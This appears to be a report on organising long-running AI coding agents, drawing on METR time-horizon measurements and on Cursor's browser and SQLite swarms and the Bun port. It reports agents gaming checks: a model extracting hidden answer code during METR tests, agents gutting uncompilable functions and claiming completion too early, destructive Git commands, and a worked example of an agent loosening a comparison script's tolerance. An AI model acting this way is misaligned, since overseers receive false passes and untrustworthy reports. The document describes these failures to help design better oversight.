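# Organising the work of long-running AI agents: current practice, evidence and the experiments still missing

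## What a long-running agent is and what its workflow must settle

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. A long-running agent is one or more agents working this way for hours or days on one assignment, such as building an application, surveying a body of research or moving an old program to a new platform. Whoever sets up the run has to design a workflow, which settles beforehand much of what a manager would normally decide along the way: the units of work and their order, what to store, how to check the results, when a person reviews progress, and when the run ends.

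### The loop and the software around it

Suppose a company wants to translate a 40,000-line invoicing program from Python into another programming language, Go. Someone types the assignment, and the harness, the software around the model, sends the model a text containing the assignment and a list of tools for reading files, writing files and running commands. The model returns a request, such as one to list the files. The harness checks that its rules allow the request, runs it, adds the output to the text and sends everything back. Through further requests, the model reads a file, writes a first Go version, runs the compiler, gets eleven error messages and rewrites the code. This continues until the model returns a response without a tool request or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

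The model retains nothing between calls, so its only information about the job is the text that the harness sends. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, defines a language-model agent as a model coupled with a harness and divides the harness into six parts. One turns raw output (logs, screenshots, error messages) into something the model can read. A context manager selects what goes into each call, a control loop decides what happens next, and an action interface turns the model's requests into real operations. The remaining two are a store for files and progress, and a layer that checks, restricts and repairs the work.

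The text sent to the model must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. This limit is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly ten tokens a line, reading the Python program once uses 400,000 tokens, and writing the Go version uses about the same number. In a window of one million tokens, that leaves 200,000 for compiler messages, test logs and rereading files, which a port requires often. In *Long-running Agents*, the engineer Osmani (2026) adds that model performance degrades well before the window is full, and that no window now planned would hold a 24-hour run.

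So a long run is usually divided into sessions, which are stretches of work that each start from a given context. When the window fills, there are two common ways to continue. With compaction, the harness replaces the earlier parts of the history with a summary and the same session continues. With a context reset, the harness ends the session and starts a new one with an empty context and a handoff, the record that one session or agent leaves for the next (or for the agent that assigned the work). Osmani borrows a comparison from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. If the agent learns in the first session that two customers have special tax rules and the handoff omits this, the agent in the second session has to rediscover the rules or will work without knowing about them.

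### Three different lengths

People call a run "long" in at least three senses: the hours it lasts by the clock, the working time a person would need for the same task, and the time for which someone can safely leave the agent alone. The Go port might run for nine hours overnight and produce what would take a programmer five weeks, and the company might still want somebody to check the work after the first forty minutes, when the agent has settled how to represent money.

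An agent's run can be shorter or longer than the human working time of its longest task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. And a run of many days need not contain any long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. In the port, translating two hundred small independent functions is likewise a short task repeated, but finding out why the invoice totals differ once all the parts are joined is a long one, because each finding only makes sense to someone who knows what has already failed.

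For human working time there is a standard measure, METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, most often 50%. METR pays professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. Written out, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

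where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the agent's predicted chance of success, h the 50% time horizon and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes 0.8, and it is always shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

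By mid-2026, the strongest models had time horizons too long for METR to measure reliably. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable; only five of its 228 tasks are that long. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended on how it counted cheating, meaning attempts that exploit bugs in the test environment or use forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded those attempts, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400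 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the horizon exceeded 270 hours. METR regards none of these numbers as robust.

METR then changed how it measures models, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, says the added tasks are far longer and more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but judgement lags behind coding. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, for example, the staff found none of them useful. Read cautiously, the 2026 evidence suggests that the best models succeed about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take a person a working day or more, though the mid-2026 measurements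 can't establish how much more.

There are also doubts about using human time as the unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

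### Why the horizon does not set the review schedule

Even a perfectly measured time horizon wouldn't tell the company how often to check its port. METR says the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may finish work that takes a human 16 hours in a fraction of that time, and it will fail at half of such tasks. The 99% horizon would be more useful to someone deciding whether to leave an agent running overnight, but METR doesn't report it because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, since they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR has found that performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic. Finally, the horizon counts all failures equally, although a port that doesn't compile requires another run, while one that gets a tax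 rule slightly wrong costs money until somebody notices.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work and 35% of those worth four to eight. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Success therefore varied more with the kind of work than with a doubling of its length, which counts against any rule of the form "look every N hours". TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds, from the same OpenAI material, that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

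In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools) and about nine minutes at Google. He puts estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark at 33 and 41 times those lengths. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR uses the time needed by a generally skilled person new to the material, and Naam grants that a specialist could be as much as ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates are three or four times as long as Naam's, so they are a poor basis for planning unattended overnight runs.

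### How errors add up over many steps

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps. In the simplest model of this, each step succeeds independently with probability p and the run succeeds only if every step does, so a run of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. With 99% success per step, a run of 69 steps succeeds about half the time, and a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 1,000 steps, which is not unusual for an overnight run, the chance of success is about 1 in 23,000.

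Long runs can still succeed because agents can notice and repair their errors, which this model leaves out. For example, when the compiler rejects a file, the agent can fix it. If an agent (or a check between steps) catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and a 100-step run succeeds about 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons largely to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

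It also leaves out that errors can be correlated. Python's built-in rounding takes an exact half to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. Go's standard rounding function rounds it away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3. An agent that treats the two as equivalent will repeat the mistake wherever the program rounds, rather than in one random file out of a hundred. If errors were perfectly correlated, one run in a hundred would be wrong at every step and the other ninety-nine would be flawless. Success per step would still be 99%, but the chance of a clean run would now be 99% as well.

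Some evidence suggests that failures do cluster. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's figures allow a rougher test. If errors were independent, doubling a task's length would square its success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI estimates 35%. This is only suggestive, because the two groups contain different tasks. Still, the 37% figure should be treated as a warning about long chains and not as a forecast for any particular run.

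### The decisions in a workflow

Every run answers the following questions. If nobody takes a decision, the harness's default settings or the agent's own behaviour will supply the answer.

1. What to ask for. The specification is the written statement of what is to be produced and what counts as done. "Port the program to Go" doesn't settle whether the new version should reproduce the old one's bugs, and an agent that gets no answer will pick one. Osmani considers writing down the done-condition before the start the most valuable single step in a long run, because it stops the agent from quietly redefining "done" halfway.
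2. How to divide it. One agent could go through the program file by file. Or a planner (an agent that sets tasks) could hand modules to several workers, the agents that carry them out. Order matters too: tax rules before the invoices that use them.
3. What to save. A saved state is a stored copy of the work from which a run can resume or be rolled back. The company might keep one after each module that passes its tests, along with notes on what the agent tried and dropped. By default, the next session gets whatever the compaction summary happened to keep.
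4. How to check it. The Go code has to compile, but that is a low bar. The company could run the old tests, feed last year's invoices through both programs and compare the totals, or use an evaluator, an agent that judges the results of others. The thing to fear is a false pass, a wrong or incomplete result that the workflow accepts as finished. If no test invoice contains an exact half cent, the rounding mistake gets through.
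5. When a person looks. A review point is a moment at which a person inspects, approves or redirects the work. Engineers tend to say "checkpoint" both for this and for a saved state, though a run can have hundreds of one and none of the other. For the port, an early review point on the handling of money would probably be worth more than a late one on everything.
6. When to stop. The rule might be that all totals match, that the budget is spent, or that three sessions have gone by without progress. Without a rule, the run ends when the agent announces that it has finished, and Osmani warns that models asked whether they are done say yes more often than they should.

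The answers constrain each other. Last year's invoices can't be used as a check until enough modules work together to produce an invoice, so how the work is divided determines how early the first real check can happen. A reviewer who finds the rounding error on the second day can easily undo it only if there is a saved state from before it spread.

### Three grades of evidence

There is plenty of advice on all six decisions, but how well it is supported varies a great deal. Some practices are widely used. Osmani finds the same elements in three Anthropic posts, including a plan file, a progress file, and the separation of doing the work from judging it, and he describes a very similar structure at Cursor, a maker of coding tools. Wide use suggests that a practice is workable, but it doesn't show that the practice helps, since teams copy one another and rarely run the same job without it.

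Other practices have reportedly worked once. Osmani relays Anthropic's account of a Boltzmann solver, a program used in cosmology, that Claude Opus 4.6 built over a few days and that agreed with an established solver to within one per cent. A single success shows that such a result is possible, but not how many similar attempts failed or whether a simpler arrangement would have worked as well.

Other practices have worked better than an alternative in a comparison, where researchers run the same model on the same tasks under two arrangements and measure the difference. One form is the ablation, which removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged to measure what that component contributes. Guo and colleagues cite an early case, SWE-agent, whose developers substantially raised results on a set of real programming problems by redesigning the interface between agent and computer without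 changing the model. Each problem was a single repair to existing software. The company can use such a comparison to choose between two arrangements for its port, to the extent that the port resembles the tasks compared.

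## How practitioners arrive at a workflow today

Most workflows for long runs come from trial and error. Someone starts a run, reads what the agents did, changes a prompt or the division of roles, and starts again. The fullest public record comes from Cursor, which makes coding tools. Its engineer Wilson Lin spent the winter of 2025–26 getting groups of agents to write a web browser called FastRender. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) gives a short account, and *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026) goes through the failed designs in order.

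### Five designs for one browser

Lin began with a single agent, Claude Opus 4.5. He asked it for a detailed plan for a browser engine and then kept telling it to "keep going". The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the whole, got stuck on difficult details and often announced success when it was far from finished. Lin decided the job was too big to hand over in one piece. He had the agent map out which parts depended on which, so that several agents could work in parallel. He started each one by hand and prompted it to continue when it stopped. The agents produced more code, but it wasn't much better, since they couldn't communicate or comment on the project as a whole. Around this time he moved from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely.

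The second design had agents of equal standing and one shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its entry. To stop two agents claiming the same task, the harness required an agent to take a lock, which only one agent could hold at a time, before changing the file. Agents held locks too long, failed to release them, tried to take locks they already had, and sometimes changed the file without one. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then dropped the locks and instead rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That cut the waiting, but agents still kept to small, safe changes, and none took on a hard part of the browser from start to finish.

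So Cursor divided the roles. A planner wrote down the approach and deliverables, and an executor took charge of the plan and assigned tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a judge, or evaluator, decided whether to run another round. This solved much of the coordination problem. But each round took as long as its slowest worker, and because all the planning came first, an agent working in a useless direction continued until the next round.

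In the fourth design, one executor also planned continuously, without waiting for all its workers. To stop the agents drifting, Cursor had them rewrite their notes file instead of adding to it, compacted their histories at the context limit, and put reminders of the goal in their prompts. It also removed the judge because it considered agents reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The executor then started to sleep at random, stop other agents, write code itself, create only a few narrow tasks and claim completion too early. Lin attributes this to one agent having too many jobs, including exploring, planning, merging other agents' changes and deciding when to stop.

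The final design is a tree. A root planner is responsible for the whole assignment and writes no code. It can give part of the work to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task and works on its own copy of the code, without contact with other workers. It then sends the planner that set the task a single handoff describing what it did and any concerns, findings or departures from the task, and the planner plans the next step. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

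In January Lin described a judge that ended each cycle, after which the next cycle started fresh. Anyone who built a harness from that post would have included a judge, but the final design in Cursor's February account doesn't have one.

### What the week-long run produced

The tree of planners ran for a week without anyone intervening. At its peak it made about 1,000 commits (recorded changes to the shared code) an hour, and over the week it made 10 million tool calls, or roughly 17 a second. In an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran simultaneously at the peak, with some 300 on each machine. Once a run had started, the only way to control it was to stop it.

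Cursor let the agents commit broken code. When it had required every commit to be correct, a single typo could halt the whole system, because workers left their own tasks to fix it and many of them got in each other's way. Without the rule, a worker could carry on and leave the typo for another agent, which usually fixed it soon afterwards. Lin describes the resulting error rate as "small and constant" but gives no figure. He adds that such a system needs a separate "green" branch of the code, which an agent regularly cleans up before release.

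On 16 January 2026, two days after Cursor's first post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the published code failed to compile with 34 errors and that none of the last hundred commits built cleanly. At the peak rate, a hundred commits would take six minutes, so the sample is too small to support the suspicion that the browser had never built. It does show that Cursor had directed the public to a version that didn't build. Lin, posting on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, replied that he had since fixed the build errors. By 19 January, Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, had followed new build instructions and got a working browser window. Google's home page and his own blog were legible, with unstyled buttons and a large plus sign in the wrong place.

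People also argued about how much of the browser was new. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had announced a rendering engine written "from scratch". Another Hacker News reader, nindalf, found existing libraries for parsing web pages, parsing style sheets and running JavaScript, and concluded that the whole thing was essentially the open-source engine Servo. That conclusion goes too far. Willison thought the rendering glitches alone showed that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing engine. But the browser did use those libraries, and the agents had chosen almost all of them. One agent added a ready-made JavaScript engine because it needed one immediately and other agents were still writing theirs. Lin's instructions hadn't said which parts the agents must write themselves. Listing the forbidden libraries for a later run solved the problem.

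Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The firm expects a change to FastRender to take about four times as long as the same change in a four-star system. It sells the tool that produced these scores, but Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer with no such interest in the verdict, came to much the same view in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He was impressed that the browser worked at all but called it incredibly bloated, since Servo and another independent engine, Ladybird, do much more in about a million lines each. Estimates of FastRender's size run from over one million to over three million lines.

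None of this makes the project a failure by its own standard, because Lin set the browser as an exercise to study how large groups of agents behave. But the run had no control. The closest comparison is a browser that embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity, built with one agent in three days, using 20,000 lines of code and no outside Rust libraries. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, opened his blog in it and found almost everything in the right place, though an image was missing. He had previously assumed that a browser would take an elaborate multi-agent harness and millions of lines of code. In reply to Imustaskforhelp on Hacker News, he said he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of parallel agents are worthwhile.

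The two browsers are not a controlled comparison, because a skilled engineer directed the single agent throughout while Lin's agents worked on their own, and FastRender was meant to cover far more of what a browser does. Still, most of the swarm's activity seems to have been unnecessary for a basic renderer.

### A second project, this time with a comparison

Cursor's next report, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, did include a comparison. Lin had the January harness and a rebuilt one each write a database engine in Rust from the 835-page manual of SQLite, a widely used database. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), a commentary that dates the report to 20 July, notes that quite a few readers took it as proof that AI had successfully rewritten SQLite. Lin's claims are narrower and mostly concern the difference between the two harnesses.

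The agents had the manual but no source code, tests, finished program or internet access. Cursor graded their work by the share of queries the new database answered correctly in a test suite from the SQLite project, which contains millions of queries with known answers. The agents never learned that the suite existed, and Cursor's staff read the code and the runs afterwards to look for cheating. The old and new harnesses used the same models and had four hours each. Cursor repeated the comparison with four mixes of models. GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the work in one, and Grok 4.5 did both in another. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work.

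| Measure | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed at four hours, lowest to highest mix | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate Rust packages, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 hybrid | 64,305 | 9,908 |
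| Lines of engine code, Opus 4.8 hybrid | 19,013 (97% of tests passed) | 4,645 (100%) |

The new harness did better with every mix, and all four of its runs eventually passed the whole suite. The difference is larger than the scores show, because with Fable 5 as planner the old harness also reached 100% in the end, but with more than six times as much code. A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same lines and someone has to decide which version to keep. The Grok run on the old harness had 70,000 of these, which means its agents were spending much of their effort on conflicting changes.

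This is better evidence than anything in the browser project, but the invoicing company still can't use it to work out which parts to copy, because Cursor changed a great deal at once. It replaced the software that records changes to the code, told planners never to let two branches of the tree decide the same question, and had agents write design decisions into shared documents. A neutral agent now settles merge conflicts, workers can flag files that have grown too large, and any agent may break central code if it leaves a note explaining why. There are also several kinds of reviewer, some of which see a worker's whole transcript while others see only the code. Lin suspects that the reviews did much to keep quality up, and that the swarm scales more because each agent's context stays uncluttered than because the agents work in parallel. He may be right, but he reports no ablation and no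 repeat runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

The old harness may also not have had a fair trial. In January Lin had named GPT-5.2 the best model for long runs, but none of the July mixes used it. Lin had also said that the prompts mattered more than the harness or the model. Cursor had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, but left it out because it went into runaway spirals under the new harness and there was no time to adjust the prompts. If the new harness can fail that badly with an unfamiliar model, some of the old harness's trouble with Grok 4.5 may have the same cause.

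Costs varied far more than scores, from $1,339 for the Opus hybrid to $10,565 for GPT-5.5 in both roles. Composer workers accounted for $411 of the first total, and GPT-5.5 workers for $9,373 of the second. Lin concludes that a large task has only a few moments that need the strongest model. The company could reasonably try this on its own port, but the choice of planner can also affect how much the workers cost. Fable 5 used fewer planning tokens than Opus 4.8 and cost slightly less as a planner, but its Composer workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's did, and the run cost substantially more.

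Two of the winter's conclusions no longer held by the summer. In January Lin wrote that workers could already handle merge conflicts themselves, which was one reason for removing the integrator. In July he wrote that they are bad at it and tend either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. Counting commits also proved a poor way to choose between designs. Cursor had chosen its winter design for throughput, and had given up correct commits to get it. In the July test the old harness with Grok 4.5 produced 68,000 commits in about two hours, some 70 times the pace of the new one, but Lin now considers most of them busywork. He reports a peak rate of around 1,000 commits a second for the new system, though the 70-to-1 ratio he gives implies that the new system's successful Grok run made only about a thousand in its first two hours.

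### A loop with almost no machinery

The "Ralph Wiggum" loop, named after a boy in *The Simpsons*, takes the opposite approach. A few lines of shell script start an agent on a prompt file and restart it on the same file whenever it stops, until somebody ends the loop. Each restart is a context reset, and the only handoff is the files (code, notes, test results) that earlier sessions left behind. The loop has no planner or evaluator, so any checking has to come from the prompt or from tests that the agent runs.

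Huntley, the loop's inventor, justifies it in *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop* as a way to avoid compaction and "context rot", the decline in a model's work as its context fills up. Dex (2026) writes in *A Brief History of Ralph* that he first used the loop in June 2025 and that it suddenly became popular in the last weeks of that year. Anthropic has since made a version that relies on a stop hook, which is code that the harness runs when the agent tries to finish. If the hook sends the agent back to work in the same session, the old history stays in the context, and the loop loses the fresh start on which Huntley's argument depends.

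Cursor's experience partly fits this. Lin's first agent, which he kept nudging along, went off course, and in January he wrote that even the later system needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift. The two practitioners reached the same idea from very different directions, so it probably has some merit. But Lin changed the model and the division of work soon after the nudging failed, and he doesn't report running one agent with restarts on the same browser, which would have tested Huntley's claim.

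### One engineer and 64 agents

The case closest to the company's Go port is Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside the browser, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, about thirteen times the size of the invoicing program. Sumner ported it in eleven days in May 2026, using about 50 scripted loops in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and up to 64 agents at a time (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). He worked for Anthropic, which had bought Bun the previous December, and had access to Claude Fable 5 before its release.

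He spent the first three hours working out with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and the model wrote up the result as a porting guide. A separate loop worked out how long each piece of memory has to stay valid, which Rust requires the programmer to state and Zig doesn't. Then he tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others with separate contexts looked only for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections.

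The full run went wrong within about two minutes. One agent used a Git command that sets unfinished changes aside, another used the command that brings them back, and a third command threw changes away, all in the same copy of the code. Sumner had the loop's instructions changed to forbid any Git command except committing a specific file. When he later asked for code that compiles, agents emptied the functions that wouldn't compile and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and after a few hours this stopped too. Instructions weren't enough for some of Bun's tests, which use up a machine's memory or network connections on purpose. He had the operating system enforce limits, but the machine still crashed several times.

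The first complete translation didn't work, and sorting out its tangled dependencies revealed some 16,000 compiler errors. The agents worked through these package by package and then turned to the tests. In two days on the test servers, failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner checked that the tests were really running and merged the port once they all passed on Linux, macOS and Windows. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year. He also reports that Claude Code has run on the new version since June. Willison (2026) found the version number of a then unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports this.

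Sumner's rewrite of Bun had two advantages that few other projects have. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged against the old program and the new one, with more than a million checks on each platform. Sumner had also written the first version himself, knew the code better than anyone, and spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, counts both among the conditions for repeating this, along with a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will go. The invoicing company might have such an engineer, but it is less likely to have such tests.

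### Reading the logs and changing the prompt

Lin and Sumner worked in much the same way, though Lin made changes between runs and Sumner made them while the agents were working. Lin's harness recorded every message, action and command output with a timestamp so that he could replay a session. He then had Cursor's own tool search the logs for patterns and compare what agents did with the instructions in their prompts. In one case, this showed that many agents were running the same Git command at once and blocking each other. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Cursor also regularly interviews agents that run on its servers, where no user sees the warnings, and passes their "confessions" about problems to the team that maintains their environment.

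Practitioners often fix a problem by rewording the prompt. A planner produced only a few tasks when told to "generate many tasks", but behaved quite differently when told to generate 20 to 100. Lin found that prohibitions such as "no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish. When rewording failed, he had the software enforce the rule. For example, agents kept writing slow code until he combined explicit instructions with enforced time limits.

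This method works very well for severe and frequent failures. If twenty agents do the work of three, the problem is obvious without a controlled experiment. Lin also argues for observing agents rather than relying on assumptions drawn from human organisations. His own project supports this, since several ideas he borrowed from company structure and distributed computing didn't work for agents. A large run also provides a lot of data on anything that happens to individual agents. A fault that affects one agent in twenty will appear about fifteen times among 300 agents.

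Faults that affect a whole run are harder to detect, because each run offers only one chance to see them. Suppose a design settles on a bad architecture in one run out of five. The chance of seeing this at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 49% for three runs and passes 95% only at fourteen. Cursor's browser research lasted about three weeks, and its longest runs took about a week each. The first simple version of the browser did end up with an architecture that could never have grown into a full one. Lin blames the specification. He may be right, but we can't rule out chance from one case.

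Logs also don't reveal every mistake. Lin found that agents could write code that leaked memory or locked up and not notice, whereas a person at the keyboard would have seen the program slow down. The rounding mistake in the company's port would be even harder to find from the logs, since each one would show code that compiles and tests that pass.

The method's greatest weakness is that it doesn't show how another design would have performed. After Cursor removed the judge, the next version of the system claimed completion too early, among other faults. Lin attributed this to an overloaded executor, but the judge may have been catching premature claims that got through once it was gone. Running the same executor with the judge restored would have helped to settle the question, but Lin reports no such run. His next design worked better, but it included several changes, so the reason remained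 a guess. GPT-5.2 also replaced Claude while the roles were still changing, so some of the credit given to the planners may belong to the model.

Changing the last design one step at a time also keeps practitioners close to the design they started with. Once Cursor had committed to hundreds of agents, it responded to each failure by looking for a better way to coordinate them, and it was an irritated outsider who tried using a single agent instead.

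### How the know-how spreads

Other teams mostly encounter these designs in simplified form. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Truell's post about the browser had over six million views, though the post acknowledged that the result only "kind of works". Anthropic had Sumner present the Bun port at one of its own events. It has also published a harness with a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and vendors give advice on when a person should review the work. These accounts have more practical detail than most research papers, but the people who write them are usually selling the tools, and companies seldom write up failed runs.

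A design can also spread through a product. On 12 February, four weeks after the first browser post, Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) announced that long-running agents based on that research were available to all subscribers on three of its paid plans. A team that uses such a product also adopts its workflow, including decisions that nobody on the team has examined. In July, Cursor reported that the January harness had failed with one of the models it tried.

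Practitioners also use instruction files such as AGENTS.md, a text file in a project's folder that coding agents read at the start of a session. It typically contains commands for building and testing the program, house rules and things to avoid. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* describes two files that embedding-shape used for the one-agent browser, one with that project's requirements and an AGENTS.md reused from project to project. Sumner's porting guide is more elaborate, with some 600 lines of rules such as which Rust libraries to avoid, and it was circulating on Hacker News before he had published his account. The SQLite project uses its file to state that it refuses code written by agents but accepts their bug reports if these include a reproducible test case (quoted in Willison, 2026).

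These files are easy to copy, and they preserve lessons that only one engineer might otherwise know. But engineers usually add a rule because one model failed once, and the rule may remain long after that model is no longer used. Lin found GPT-5.6 Sol more sensitive than other models to literal and emphasised wording, so a warning in capitals that helped last year's agent might mislead this year's. Cursor lets the agents write the file. Its "Field Guide" is a folder that the agents maintain within a fixed number of lines, and the harness puts the folder's index into every new agent's context. Lin calls the early results promising, but he reports no run without the guide.

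Much less is known about how ordinary teams set up their runs. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the Berkeley Haas School of Business, reports the first findings from a study that followed 200 employees of an American technology company from April to December 2025. According to Willison (2026), the study found that people using AI tools fell into a rhythm of managing several pieces of work at once. Willison recognised both the productivity gain and the exhaustion from his own experience. The study covers general AI use at one company, so it doesn't show how anyone organised a run of several days. It does suggest that the person in charge of such a run will often have other work open too, which leaves less attention for reading logs than Sumner gave to his one port.

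## Writing the task and dividing it into units

Instructions for a ten-minute job can be brief, because the user will see a wrong result and correct it. Nobody is there to correct the agent during an overnight run, so the specification should state how to recognise a finished result, what the agent must leave alone, which goal takes priority when two conflict, how much time and money the run may use, and what to do when the agent gets stuck.

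### A specification for the port

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs for up to 20 hours and published the instructions. These told each agent how many hours it had and explained that its folder would be graded as it stood when time ran out, with a score of zero if there was no working build. Once the agent had a working build, every later change had to leave it working. If the agent believed it had finished, it had to keep comparing its program with the original on new inputs. It was also told to make its own decisions and carry on, because nobody would answer questions.

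A specification for the invoicing company could be just as short:

- Task: port the Python program in the folder "old" to Go, in the folder "new".
- Done when: the Go program reproduces every invoice from last year, with each amount equal to the cent.
- Leave alone: the Python code, the stored invoices and the script that compares them. Reproduce the old program's bugs and list them in a file.
- Priorities: correct amounts first, then a program that always builds, then readable code. Speed doesn't matter.
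- Limits: 12 hours, $600, four agents at once, and only the outside libraries on the attached list.
- If blocked: do what the Python program does, write down the decision and go on. Skip anything that would email or charge a customer.

The list of libraries is there because the agents building Cursor's browser chose libraries that Lin's instructions hadn't ruled out. The comparison script is off limits because an agent could edit it to make the test pass.

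Suppose the second line had said "invoices should match, apart from small rounding differences". In the first hour, the agent finds amounts that are one cent off because Python and Go round differently. The specification seems to allow this, so the agent lets the script accept a one-cent difference per line. In the fourth hour, some totals still differ, so it extends the allowance to whole invoices, accepting a difference of 40 cents on an invoice of 40 lines. The next session reads in the handoff that all invoices match within tolerance. When a later module drops a 30-cent surcharge, the script accepts that too. A person watching would have objected to the one-cent allowance, but by morning the error is in every module that handles money, and the log shows only successful comparisons.

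There is little controlled evidence on what to put in a specification, and the best of it concerns a single instruction. Lyu and colleagues told the agent to try out every command of the original program before writing its own, record the results and check them all at the end. On hard tasks, this raised the share of hidden tests that GPT-5.6 Sol passed by 6.7 percentage points on average and cost 50% more. The median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the improvement. One of them, a database tool, went from 47% to 75%. The instruction made almost no difference for two newer models. On four tasks that had no original program to run, they told the agent to check every example in the written description instead, and it did worse on all four. An instruction that helps one model on one kind of task therefore needs to be tested again when the model or the kind of task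 changes.

### Planning before the run or during it

The company can have the whole plan written before work starts, or let a planner set new tasks as results come in. Planning in advance lets the company settle shared questions once, such as how the Go code represents money, and lets a person read the plan before the run has cost much. It suits a port fairly well because the old program already shows what has to exist at the end. Planning during the run suits work in which early results change the later tasks, such as a research survey where an early paper can make half the questions pointless.

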